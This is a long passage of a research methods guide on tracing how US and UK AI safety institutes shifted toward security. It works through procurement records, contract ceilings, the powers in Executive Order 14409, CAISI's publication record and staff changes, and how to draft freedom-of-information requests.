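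The description has enough numbers to roughly split the contract between uplift and impact studies. The uplift studies need about 4,000 people, at 200 per study, and the impact studies need 20,000 to 40,000, at the typical 1,000 per study. By number of participants, most of the contract is therefore about effects on people. But each uplift participant spends about four hours, for a total of 16,000 hours, while each impact participant spends 10 to 90 minutes, for a total of 3,300 to 60,000 hours. The impact studies could therefore account for anywhere from 17% to 79% of participants' time. A coder should report that range or ask for the order forms.

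Even the low figure adds to the official account. When the government announced the Institute's new name, it emphasized risks with security implications, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. Six months later, the Institute was paying for research with tens of thousands of volunteers on AI's effects. But the notice has no end date, so the £5 million can't be counted in a single year's total.

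DSIT's *AI Safety Institute Commercial Framework* (2025), a notice published on January 15, 2025, provides a baseline from a month before the renaming. It described a possible £19.5 million arrangement for buying research over three years in nine areas, including chemistry and biology, cyber misuse, criminal misuse, persuasion and wider societal impacts. The Institute was therefore already looking for suppliers in criminal misuse before the February announcement presented a team in that field as new. It also expected suppliers to hold material marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, a label for sensitive government information within the lowest tier of the British classification system. The same label on a later contract would therefore be poor evidence that the renaming brought more secrecy. DSIT made no commitment to buy anything, so the £19.5 million doesn't belong in a spending total.

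### A purchase by NIST for CAISI

On May 29, 2025, days before the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute, NIST posted an amended notice seeking suppliers to test what AI models know about chemistry and biology. The notice, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), lists the buyer as the AI Safety Institute, which works on "AI safety across the spectrum of risks". NIST warned that it still lacked approvals required under President Trump's cost-cutting order and might cancel the purchase.

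NIST went ahead and signed agreements with five suppliers on August 14, with a ceiling of $3 million and the option to place orders for up to five years. The award notice lists only Battelle in the supplier field and the other four in the description, so a search of the supplier field alone would miss them. NIST commits no money until it places an order. Federal Compass' *AI ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES BOA*, on a commercial site that republishes federal data, lists one order, dated October 17, for $331,800 to the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. It also gives $3 million as the ceiling for SecureBio's individual agreement. If the five suppliers share that ceiling, as the wording of the award notice suggests, adding up their separate entries would overstate the ceiling as $15 million.

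Four days after the order, another of the five announced its selection. IC News' *NIST CAISI awards Signature Science BOA* describes the work as aligned with America's AI Action Plan, and quotes a director of the company on threats to "national defense and homeland security". NIST was already seeking bids in May 2025, two months before the White House published that plan. The contract number shows that the tests began as safety work under the old name, though someone who read only the announcement might think the plan had led to them.

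NIST also changed its wording. *Sources Sought Notice for Dataset Generation, Annotation, and Translation for AI systems* (2025), from September, opens with the same two sentences about AI's opportunities and harms as the May notice, but replaces the phrase about a spectrum of risks with a statement that CAISI was created to respond to new national security concerns. For the chemical and biological tests, this fits relabeling better than a change in the work, because the justification changed after the purchase had begun.

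A second purchase is easier to miss because its record doesn't name CAISI and NIST made it through an existing arrangement for general cybersecurity support. According to HigherGov (2025), another commercial copy of federal data, NIST ordered cyber tests for frontier models from Analygence in late summer 2025, for up to $2.1 million. The evidence that the tests are for CAISI is the order's reference number, OU00-25-NEW-055. The chemical and biological agreement is numbered OU00-25-NEW-053, which suggests that the same part of NIST requested both.

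In March 2026 CAISI looked for a company to host open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. NIST's *AI Model Hosting and Inference* (2026) justifies the purchase by the center's task of evaluating such models for national security risks. CAISI wanted new models running on machines in the United States within a few business days of their release. The supplier would need controls for "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret. This requirement is a modest sign of security handling, though federal agencies routinely impose it on any supplier that holds such information. MeriTalk's *NIST seeks industry to host AI models for national security reviews* treats the notice as part of NIST's "safety agenda", but the notice doesn't use the word "safety".

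NIST was also buying work with no security theme. OrangeSlices AI's *GBS beats out 19 to win NIST Artificial Intelligence Standards Development* reports a four-year task worth up to $7.3 million for support with AI standards and risk management.

### Ceilings and obligations

The largest gap between a ceiling and an obligation is in the Pentagon's deals with AI developers. In June 2025 it announced a $200 million agreement with OpenAI for prototypes of military and administrative AI, and in July it announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI with ceilings of $200 million each. The Pentagon could spend up to $800 million on the four deals, but when it signed with OpenAI it obligated $1,999,998, or 1% of that deal's ceiling.

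| Award | Ceiling | Obligated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, military prototypes | $200m | $2.0m at signing | 1% |
| SecureBio, chemical and biological tests | $3.0m | $0.3m by late 2025 | 11% |
| GBS, AI standards support | $7.3m | $1.8m at award | 24% |
| Analygence, cyber tests | $2.1m | $0.8m by late 2025 | 39% |

Contract length matters as much. Of NIST's three purchases, the two on security topics make up 41% of the combined ceilings. But the cyber order lasts one year, the standards task lasts four, and the chemical and biological agreements last up to five. Dividing each ceiling by the contract's length raises the security share to 60%. Three contracts are too few to describe NIST's priorities, but researchers would face the same choice between total and annual ceilings with a larger sample. Obligations by year are the best measure, and ceilings are best used to show what an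 agency might do later.

British notices can contain two values as well. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), an award to the research organization Rethink Priorities, has an initial estimate of £2.5 million and a total of £5 million, neither of which is a record of payments.

### Deals that hide the work

The OpenAI award was an "other transaction agreement". Congress allows the Pentagon and some other agencies to use these agreements outside ordinary procurement rules, mainly for research and prototypes. They are meant partly to attract companies that avoid government paperwork. USAspending has traditionally left them out, so researchers need the federal procurement data available through SAM.gov and the Pentagon's daily contract announcements. Many of these agreements go to a firm that manages a consortium of companies, in which case the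 record lists the manager and may omit the company that builds the system. If a prototype succeeds, the Pentagon can often move to production without a new competition, so the first agreement may be the only one with a public explanation.

Under a framework agreement, a buyer agrees terms with one or more suppliers in advance and places orders later. The agreement's general title hides the specific work, and the orders may get little description or no notice. The database field that records competition can also be misleading for these orders. DSIT filed its contracts with Rethink Priorities and Pattern Labs under awards made "without prior publication of a call for competition", but the number of bids distinguishes them. The Rethink Priorities contract was filed that way because it was an order under an existing purchasing system, and 18 organizations bid for it. For the Pattern Labs contract,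 the department approached only one company because it believed no other could do the work.

Subcontracted work is hard to trace in contract databases. DSIT's *AISI Evaluation Sourcing Fund Administration* (2025), published in October, lists a £2.3 million contract with Smarter Society to run a fund through which UK AISI would obtain outside tests of dangerous capabilities and "massively increase" its collection. A coder who looked up that company would learn almost nothing about which dangers the tests cover or who wrote them. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) describes a similar plan by the Institute for the International AI Safety Report, in which an outside body would hire and pay the writers. American contractors have to report their larger direct subcontracts, but not the subcontracts below those.

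### Earlier counts of government AI spending

Researchers at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, have published the best-known counts. The second of their three reports, *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (Larson, Denford and colleagues, 2024), covers federal contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. It compares 472 contracts from the five years to August 2022 with 489 new ones from the following year. Obligations rose from $261 million to $675 million, and potential value rose from $355 million to $4.56 billion, an increase of almost 1,200%.

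Nearly all of the second increase, the rise in potential value, came from new contracts under which agencies had obligated no money. Of these, 226 had a ceiling of $15 million each and 25 had a ceiling of $30 million each. Their ceilings total $4.14 billion, or 98% of the increase.

The choice of measure also changes how far spending seems to have moved to the military. The Defense Department's share of potential value rose from 76% to 95%. TIME reported from the same study that the department's obligations, the money committed, rose from $190 million to $557 million. That raised its share of obligations from 73% to 83%, about half the increase in its share of potential value.

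*Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) extends the count to March 2026. It found 1,743 new contracts, with $7.2 billion obligated and a potential value of $91.8 billion, of which the Defense Department had 98.9%. It reports that obligations grew by 966% from the 2024 study, but the two totals cover different sets of contracts. The 2024 totals must include older contracts, because that study counts 657 defense contracts but added only 489 contracts of all kinds. The 2026 totals appear to cover only new contracts, over two and a half years. New obligations per year grew about sevenfold, or nearly twelvefold if the 2024 data cover the longer period that the 2026 report assigns to them.

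The keyword search would miss NIST's order for cyber tests, whose description mentions "frontier models" but not AI. It may also have matched company names. In the first Brookings data, the supplier with the most contracts was AI Solutions, with 69, and the one with the highest contract value was AI Signal Research. Reading a sample of those contracts would show whether the work involved AI.

*Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), from GovWin, a company that sells market research to contractors, reports $5.6 billion in obligations over three years, with growth of only 6%. That is about eight times the Brookings total from 2024, which covers a partly overlapping period. GovWin probably counts more kinds of work as AI. If so, some of the growth in the Brookings series may come from officials adding a fashionable term to descriptions of work they were already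 buying.

### What contracts leave out

Classified contracts are missing from all four databases, so a search can't show how much the NSA or GCHQ pays companies to test models. An unclassified notice may still mention a classified annex or require staff with security clearances, and both are worth recording. Some contracts are missing for other reasons, such as late publication, and a freedom-of-information request may produce those.

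Unpaid work doesn't appear in contract databases either. NIST reports that CAISI has voluntary agreements with several developers to test their models for "priority national security capabilities". If these agreements involve no payment, some of the center's most important security work is missing from its contract total. Grants also need a separate search, although some appear in contract databases. For example, Contracts Finder has two entries, from March and July 2025, for UK AISI's Challenge Fund, which offers grants of £50,000 to £200,000.

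The Pentagon's 98.9% shows that the military is the main buyer of what officials describe as AI. It doesn't measure securitization, because AI is usually the tool in these contracts rather than the threat, as in most of the British Budget's AI security projects. The codebook would therefore exclude most of these contracts.

Defense contracts can still be evidence about control. Johansen and Kruck (2025), in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, argue that governments want private developers' expertise but also want to direct how they use it, and that the two aims conflict. Officials can use contracts to exert control by making payment depend on strict obligations. Denford and colleagues describe a 2026 dispute that made this conflict public, in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its tools for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the defense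 secretary labeled the company a supply chain risk. Officials treated the supplier's refusal, rather than its models' capabilities, as the security problem. By contrast, a contract to test whether Anthropic's models help people write malware would count as AI risk work, whichever department paid for it.

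## Reading organizational charts, mandates and outputs

Contracts and job adverts show what an AI office does, but they rarely show who can give it orders or stop it from publishing. Researchers can find that in organizational charts, lists of duties, executive orders, delegations of authority and agreements with other organizations. They can then compare these documents with what the office releases. CAISI is a good example because control over it shifted several times in 2026 and officials announced only some of the changes.

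### Keeping a dated log

An organizational chart shows who supervises whom, and a mandate page lists an office's duties. An order, or a delegation of authority from one official to another, shows who may make decisions. An agreement shows what each side has promised, such as early access to a model. Agencies often overwrite these documents, so researchers should save dated copies and look for older versions in web archives.

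Researchers can log each change to an office as a change in reporting lines, decision rights or outputs. A decision right is the authority to approve or block something, and outputs are what the office releases, such as test reports and guidance. These can change separately, as when an office keeps its place on the chart but loses the right to publish.

Each change needs both an effective date and an announcement date, since officials may announce it before or after it takes effect. DSIT (2026) gives both in its accounting officer system statement, in which the department's most senior official explains who is accountable for what. For example, DSIT took over responsibility for severe space weather on December 1, 2025, and the government announced this on December 17.

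The log also needs a column for the kind of evidence, which matters a great deal in the American case.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Heading | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 27 | CAISI chairs a taskforce on security testing that includes the NSA | starting point | official slides |
| April | CAISI's new director leaves within days | reporting line | press reports; unnamed officials for the reason |
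| about April | Commerce secretary invites two White House officials to help run CAISI | reporting line | unnamed official, secondhand |
| June 2 | NSA director gains the decision on "covered" models | decision right | text of the order |
| by June 9 | White House officials tell CAISI to stop publishing assessments | output | unnamed officials |
| July 17 and 23 | CAISI publishes two assessments | output | the publications |
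| July 20 | CAISI's next director resigns, and NIST's director fills in | reporting line | named spokespeople |
| October 4 | Director of National Intelligence takes charge of a new AI force | reporting line | the president's announcement |
| October 12 | Press reports a plan to move three CAISI officials to the White House | reporting line | unnamed official, secondhand |
| November 8 | Press reports that CAISI officials answer informally to the White House | reporting line | two unnamed former officials |

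Four of these entries rest entirely on unnamed officials, so a study should report what the log shows both with and without them. Without them, it shows that security officials gained one important decision and the lead of a new AI force, while CAISI lost two directors and kept publishing. When they are included, it shows White House officials taking over a civilian testing body.

### CAISI's position in the spring

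CAISI appears on neither the current nor the proposed organizational chart in NIST's 2027 budget submission. The current chart includes the Baldrige Performance Excellence Program, which gives awards to well-run organizations, and several small offices within the semiconductor program. But NIST asked in the same document to more than double CAISI's budget, so the omission doesn't mean that CAISI was unimportant or about to close.

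CAISI may not be a formally established unit. The proposed chart follows a reorganization notice sent to congressional committees on April 8, 2026, so NIST had a recent opportunity to add the center. If CAISI has no formal place in the structure, officials may be able to redirect its staff without sending Congress another notice.

Slides dated March 27 that NIST (2026) prepared for its advisory committee are more useful than the charts. They present CAISI alongside the Information Technology Laboratory as one of NIST's main AI efforts and describe it as a "central hub" for testing models within the government. CAISI chaired a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), whose members included the NSA, the Pentagon, the departments of Energy and Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. One of its goals was to pass findings to the government's national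 security community.

CAISI was already testing for security risks and sharing results with security agencies before the June order. A study that began in June could easily make both practices look new.

The slides also describe CAISI's agreements with three leading AI developers. CAISI's testers get access to models before and after release, and the developers waive their terms of service so the testers can try to break the safeguards. CAISI and the developers share results confidentially. CAISI therefore has a commercial reason, separate from any security concern, to keep some findings on American models private.

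### Who decides under Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the country ahead in AI. Section 3 of the order gave several agencies until August 1 to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for working with developers.

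Orders like this distribute power through small differences in wording. The text from the White House uses four formulas in that section.

| Wording | Officials | Their role |
|---|---|---|
| "shall" | Treasury secretary; NSA director, for the Pentagon; head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), for Homeland Security | do the work |
| "in consultation with" | national cyber director, for the White House chief of staff; president's science adviser; NIST's director, for Commerce | give advice, which the others needn't follow |
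| "in coordination with" | other agencies | take part where appropriate |
| "shall be made by" | NSA director | decide |

The last formula comes from a sentence that begins "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", and readers disagree about what the determination is. The preceding sentence concerns the threshold at which a model counts as "covered", so the most literal reading is that the director sets that threshold. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, takes the determination to be the final decision on whether a given model crosses the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes it to mean both decisions. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote in a letter to two White House officials that the director decides when to share assessments with developers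 and researchers.

I find the Federation's reading the most plausible, because a threshold is of little use unless someone applies it. But the log should contain the quoted sentence, with the interpretation in a separate column, in case later guidance settles the matter.

On any of these readings, Commerce has a weak position. The NSA director must consult the national cyber director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and other Pentagon officials, but not NIST. The order doesn't mention CAISI. In March the NSA was a member of a taskforce that CAISI chaired. By June the NSA director was making a central decision about frontier models, and NIST, CAISI's parent agency, could only advise on the process behind it.

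Other details make the change look smaller. The process covers only cyber capabilities, so it excludes CAISI's chemical and biological testing. The order does not abolish the TRAINS taskforce. Developers can ignore the framework, because the order rules out mandatory licensing.

An earlier draft would have given Commerce even less. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, compares that May draft with the signed text. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access to a covered model, instead of 30, and left the Commerce secretary out of the consultation. Someone evidently argued for Commerce between May and June and won a small concession. Researchers should collect drafts where they can, because the final text alone would make the outcome look like a plain defeat for the department.

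### Did CAISI stop publishing?

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that national cyber director Sean Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The article, reprinted by Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited "people familiar with the matter", who also said CAISI was still testing models internally. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work in response, but the article quotes no confirmation or denial from her.

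The same people said that the White House made CAISI take down a May announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. A June 4 copy of NIST's news list for the center has no item about the three companies. Its first item is about a Chinese model that CAISI tested in April. This fits their account, though CAISI could have posted the announcement elsewhere.

Several later documents mention the halt but don't make it more certain. Budd's letter of June 26 refers to "reports" and cites the Wall Street Journal. Hickok's criticism of the halt also relies on press coverage. A coder who counted these as separate confirmations would count one newspaper article three times.

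A November Associated Press report, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), made the broader claim that the center "has stopped publishing its research". But the center had published at least two assessments since the June order.

| Model assessed | Published | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek models | September 30, 2025 | – |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 12, 2025 | 73 |
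| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 1, 2026 | 140 |
| GLM-5.2 | July 17, 2026 | 77 |
| Kimi K3, with UK AISI | July 23, 2026 | 6 |

All five assessments are of Chinese models. The NIST news list would have been a poor basis for this count because none of its summaries mention Kimi K2 Thinking.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated July 8, and CAISI (2026) released it nine days later, 31 days after the model came out. CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, released before the reported halt, followed that model by 36 days. If there was a halt in June, it ended or allowed exceptions two weeks before the order's 60-day deadline, and it did not visibly delay this report.

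*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is even harder to reconcile with a general ban, because it gives detailed results on cyber capabilities, the subject of the classified benchmark. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

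Both press reports could still be accurate, since CAISI may have paused in June, published in July and then stopped again. But the apparent lack of publications since July is weak evidence of a second halt. On November 24, the NIST page for the renamed center still displayed GLM-5.2 as its news item and not the later Kimi K3 assessment, so it could have left out others. Even if there were no others, the 124 days since the Kimi K3 assessment were still shorter than the 140-day gap that ended in May.

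A simple calculation gives a sense of how often such gaps occur by chance. If an office publishes r reports a year at random times, the probability of none in a period of t years is

$$P(0)=e^{-rt}$$

If CAISI published reports at random times, averaging four a year, the probability of 124 days without one would be e^(−4 × 124/365), or about 26%. But CAISI writes reports when important models come out, so a better test is to list the major Chinese models released after July and check whether it reported on any of them.

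The type of output matters too. The center issued its ten practices for AI agents in the autumn, so it was still releasing some documents. The Associated Press may have meant only research on models.

The record better supports a narrower complaint from Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, who asked Commerce in August why CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The president's 2025 AI Action Plan had called for such evaluations "as appropriate". CAISI reported that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers matched about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. Its key findings on GLM-5.2 don't cover censorship. Neither does its assessment of Kimi K3, but in that case the testers ran only selected cyber tests because of limits in how the model was hosted.

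The reports may also have become less detailed. In December, CAISI listed each American model's scores by name. Its text on Kimi K3 makes the comparison with "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them. CAISI had tested those models with their safeguards switched off, so naming the best one might have helped attackers choose which to use. Two reports are too few to show a trend, but a coder could record which models and topics each assessment covers.

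### Comparing plans with outputs

NIST's budget submission includes a target for published reports on frontier models. With the new money, CAISI would publish 8 in fiscal 2027, 10 in 2028 and 12 a year from 2029, compared with 4, 4 and 5 without it.

The five assessments in the table don't count toward the fiscal 2027 target, because that year began on October 1, 2026. The DeepSeek report came out on September 30, 2025, the last day of fiscal 2025. That leaves four assessments for fiscal 2026, or three if a coder excludes the Kimi K3 assessment as preliminary and joint. CAISI therefore published about as much in the year of the reported halt as NIST expects from it in fiscal 2027 with no extra money.

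Comparing the periods before and after the order gives a similar result. CAISI published three assessments in the year before June 2, 2026 and two in the seven weeks after it. Comparing only the two months on either side of the order would show a doubling, from one to two, but counts this small are weak evidence.

By November 24, fiscal 2027 was 55 days old. At a steady pace, a target of four would imply 0.6 reports by then, and a target of eight 1.2. A count of zero on that date therefore doesn't yet suggest that the center will miss either target, though a count of zero the following summer would.

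The targets also suggest that NIST's leaders did not plan to withdraw their work from public view, since an agency with that plan would be unlikely to promise Congress twice as many public reports. But NIST could keep this promise by publishing only on Chinese models, so analysts should count the reports separately by the developer's country and by topic.

### Who directs the center's staff

CAISI had three heads in 2026, none of them from a security agency. Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, left in April after a few days (four, according to Khanna). The Wall Street Journal's sources said the White House had asked him to resign, and some officials believed the reason was the administration's feud with Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term, succeeded him in late April (Mitchell 2026, *Head of Federal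 AI Safety Org Resigns*).

Fall resigned on July 20. Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) quotes two named Commerce spokespeople, one confirming the resignation and the other saying that NIST director Arvind Raman would be acting director. According to Quartz (2026), Commerce gave no reason and promised a new director in the coming weeks. The post was still vacant in November.

A press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), issued by its Democratic members, cites "public reporting" that the White House had ousted both Burns and Fall. For Fall, this goes beyond what Commerce confirmed, so the log should record his departure as established and the cause as unknown. Khanna asked the department to answer questions by September 1 about both men, the removed announcement and the reported halt. A written answer would be more useful to a researcher than more articles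 that quote each other.

The next reported change was in who directs the staff. The Information, an online news outlet, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. According to the story, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage CAISI. If so, White House involvement began around April, before the June order and probably for other reasons.

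In November the Associated Press reported, citing two former officials, that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The report partly supports the October story because it relies on different sources. But the October story described a planned transfer rather than an informal request, and a researcher should treat both stories as interview evidence that someone else collected.

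An informal reporting line won't appear on a chart, but researchers can look for its effects by asking who assigns the center's tests, who sees the results first, who approves a report for release and who chooses new staff. If the three officials formally went on loan to the White House, an agreement between the two offices should state their duties and dates. The time between finishing a report and publishing it may also be a clue. It was nine days for GLM-5.2, and a much longer wait for later reports might mean another office had begun to review them.

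Moving staff to the White House isn't necessarily securitization. Cairncross is responsible for cybersecurity, and Kratsios for science and technology policy. If the staff answer mainly to Kratsios, the move has increased political control without putting security officials in charge.

The Super Intelligence Force is ambiguous in the same way. Its leader, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, told an interviewer in September that AI was a "national security issue", according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The previous "AI czar" was David Sacks, a technology investor. But Clayton used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, and only one of his three fellow leaders, a Pentagon research official, comes from a security body. Their announced duties include talking to consumers and religious organizations, and CBS News' *Trump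 announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that they answer to Trump and his chief of staff.

### Arguments for and against the change

The administration's case is mostly about coordination. A White House official told The Information that problems working with Commerce were the reason to bring CAISI's leaders closer to the people who make AI decisions. The Associated Press also cites people who think closeness to Trump could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. That is plausible, since the center does not appear on its own agency's organizational charts.

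The argument for keeping the benchmark classified is stronger. Hickok, who opposes the order, acknowledges that secrecy stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Budd supports the NSA's role because of its cybersecurity expertise, and saw no conflict in also asking the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

Critics worry about independence and oversight. The Associated Press reports a fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the AI industry. Hickok objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs. The Federation of American Scientists argues that an agency that both sets and applies a standard has nobody to catch its mistakes. The federation proposes that federally funded research centers check the benchmark,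 since they already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. NIST would publish the criteria for choosing "trusted partners", the organizations that get early access to covered models, and cleared agencies would keep the final decision.

The Federation's proposal shows the limits of the case for secrecy. Publishing test questions could help an attacker, but publishing the criteria for trusted partners or the number of covered models probably wouldn't. If officials classify those as well, they must have another reason besides protecting the tests.

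By the plan's signs of securitization, the order is good evidence that security officials took charge of one decision. The benchmark also fits the plan's sign about classified outputs, although CAISI continued to publish reports. The Wall Street Journal attributes the administration's change of approach to models such as Anthropic's Mythos, which can carry out cyberattacks. These new capabilities explain why the government wanted more cyber testing, but CAISI was already doing such testing, so they don't explain why the NSA director was given the decision.

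According to the newspaper's sources, Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over testing, while other officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. This fits Bigo's argument that agencies compete for missions. But the sources had taken sides in the dispute, so their account needs checking against memos and meeting records.

### A British transfer in the other direction

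On June 3, 2025, the British government announced that responsibility for cyber security would move from the Cabinet Office to DSIT. The Cabinet Office supports the prime minister and houses the government's national security staff. DSIT was a civilian department whose stated priorities were economic growth, better public services, jobs and online safety. The work went to DSIT's Government Digital Service, which builds the government's websites and online services.

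The work was about security both before and after the move, so coding it by topic would show no change, while coding it by who handles it would show a shift away from the center of government and its security staff. In the American case, the reported shift was toward the center.

DSIT may have taken on this cyber security work for convenience, so the British transfer doesn't prove that officials had stopped treating cyber security as a security matter. The department announced three other transfers that year, covering the national space agency, the body that funds rural broadband, and severe space weather. The cyber security work also falls outside the codebook's definition of AI risk work, which excludes protecting the government's own computers.

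The British case is still useful for comparison. If a study of AI bodies finds responsibilities moving toward security officials while similar work moves the other way, a general drift toward security can't explain the result. The British case is also much easier to document, because the department published the old owner, the new owner and the date. But the system statement's diagram of accountable bodies doesn't list UK AISI separately, because the Institute sits inside the core department. Tracing who could approve or block one of the Institute's reports would require the internal delegations, which DSIT's statement doesn't include.

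## Making freedom-of-information requests

Researchers can request internal delegations and many other unpublished records under freedom-of-information (FOI) laws. Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 and the US Freedom of Information Act of 1966 give people anywhere in the world a right to recorded information that public bodies hold. Officials don't have to explain decisions or create new records, so a request is more likely to produce a staffing table than an explanation of why a team shrank.

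### Procedure in Britain and the United States

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | government departments and most other public bodies | federal agencies, but not Congress, the courts or the president's immediate staff |
| Time limit | 20 working days, with extra time to weigh the public interest | 20 working days, or 30 in "unusual circumstances" |
| Cost | usually free, but the body can refuse if the search would cost too much | academics and journalists usually pay only for copies after the first 100 pages |
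| First challenge | internal review by the same body | appeal within the agency, with at least 90 days to file |
| Next challenge | the regulator, then a tribunal | federal court |

Requests about UK AISI go to the government department it belongs to. In July 2026 the prime minister moved the Institute from DSIT to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. Older staffing files may still be with whichever department took over the rest of DSIT's work, and a requester can ask the Cabinet Office who holds them. Reorganizations can also delay replies for a long time. *Department for Business and Trade* (2026), a page by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), records an April 2026 enforcement notice about requests affected by a February 2023 reorganization. The ICO, which regulates freedom of information, became the Information Commission on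 September 30, 2026, as it had announced (ICO 2026).

The British law doesn't cover GCHQ. The American law covers the NSA, but the agency can withhold many of its records. When a body is outside the law, a researcher can ask a department that deals with it. Ministers exempted ARIA, a government agency that funds research, but the investigative outlet Democracy for Sale reports in *Government transparency hits new record low* that it won a legal battle that forced the government to disclose key documents about ARIA.

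Requests about CAISI go to NIST. If the center's leaders formally moved to the White House, access to their new records would depend on which office they joined. The Freedom of Information Act covers the White House science office, but not staff whose only job is to advise the president.

The Cabinet Office's *Freedom of Information statistics* (2026) show that British central government answered 89% of requests on time in the first quarter of 2026, up from 76% a year earlier, and granted 37% of resolvable requests in full. In the United States, requesters can sue once an agency misses its deadline. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a conservative advocacy group, sued NIST and the Commerce Department in January 2024 over two requests from November 2023. Mintz (2025), a law firm, describes a similar suit over requests about the use of AI in writing federal rules, which four agencies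 had allegedly left unanswered for at least two months. Suing is expensive, but requesters in Britain can complain to the regulator for free.

### Drafting a request

Someone who asks the Cabinet Office for "all documents on AI security" will probably get nothing, because the request doesn't specify which records would count and the search would cost too much.

British central government can refuse a request if the work would cost more than £600. Officials must value staff time at £25 an hour, so the limit is 24 hours. According to the ICO's *Charging a fee and cost limits*, they can count the time it takes to find, retrieve and extract the information, but not the time to decide on exemptions or black out text. If searching each person's files took 15 minutes, a search covering UK AISI's roughly 200 staff would take 50 hours and cost £1,250, more than twice the limit.

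If a request would exceed the cost limit, officials don't have to search up to that limit and release what they have found. The ICO explained this to a requester who challenged one of its own refusals. The regulator also used the cost limit to refuse a request whose scope it described as "very broad". That request had at least 13 parts, one of which asked for figures going back to 1984.

A better request asks for one kind of figure from one body:

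> Please send me the number of full-time-equivalent staff in each team of the AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) on the last day of each quarter from March 31, 2024 to September 30, 2026. Please use the team names that applied on each date. If a team had fewer than five people, please write "under 5" instead of leaving it out. I would like the figures in a spreadsheet. If the work would exceed the cost limit, please send only the figures for March and September of each year. If another department holds the earlier figures, please tell me which one.

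This covers 11 dates, which at half an hour each would take 5.5 hours and cost £137.50. Four of the dates come before the renaming, which is enough to check for an earlier trend. The "under 5" option makes it harder to refuse the whole table on the ground that small numbers could identify people. If the requester asks for a dataset in a reusable electronic form, British law also requires officials to supply it that way where practicable.

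A second request could ask how many of those posts required Security Check clearance or Developed Vetting on the same dates. This count would measure one of the plan's signs of securitization directly, without relying on the job adverts that happen to survive. Sending the request after the first reply arrives is safer, because a dispute over national security could otherwise delay the basic staff numbers.

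Splitting a big request into several small ones seldom avoids the cost limit. The ICO's *Requests where the cost of compliance exceeds the appropriate limit (section 12)* explains that officials can add up the cost of requests from one person, or from people acting together, if the requests are for similar information and arrive within 60 working days of each other. Officials who refuse a request on cost usually have to help the requester write a narrower version.

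Cost refusals are common. British central government withheld information in full or in part for 8,701 requests from April to June 2025, and 27% of these exceeded the cost limit (Cabinet Office, *Freedom of Information statistics*). Press Gazette's *Publishers warn reduced FOI cost limit would put public-interest information 'beyond scrutiny'* describes reports from early 2026 that ministers were considering a lower limit, which could make such refusals more common. Publishers opposed the change partly because officials don't have to weigh the public interest before refusing on cost. The 24-hour limit still applied in October, when *Freedom of Information in the news* (Miller, 2026) covered a call to lift it.

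### Real requests about the AI institutes

In September 2024, the day after the AI Safety Institute announced a conference in San Francisco, someone sent DSIT five questions about it. DSIT's *Response* (2024) came within a week and explained how the department chose guests and whether it would pay their travel costs. The requester had also asked for the invitees' names "and/or the organisations they will represent". DSIT withheld the names as personal data and described the main audience as companies that had signed a set of safety commitments, without listing them. A separate question about organizations would have made it harder for DSIT to leave them out.

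DSIT also said it hadn't yet decided the Institute's budget for attending. The request came two months before the conference, and one sent in December might well have produced a figure. DSIT's *FOI2024-00383* (2024) covers a better-timed request from the same month, for the department's spending on the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. The department disclosed the information in 18 days.

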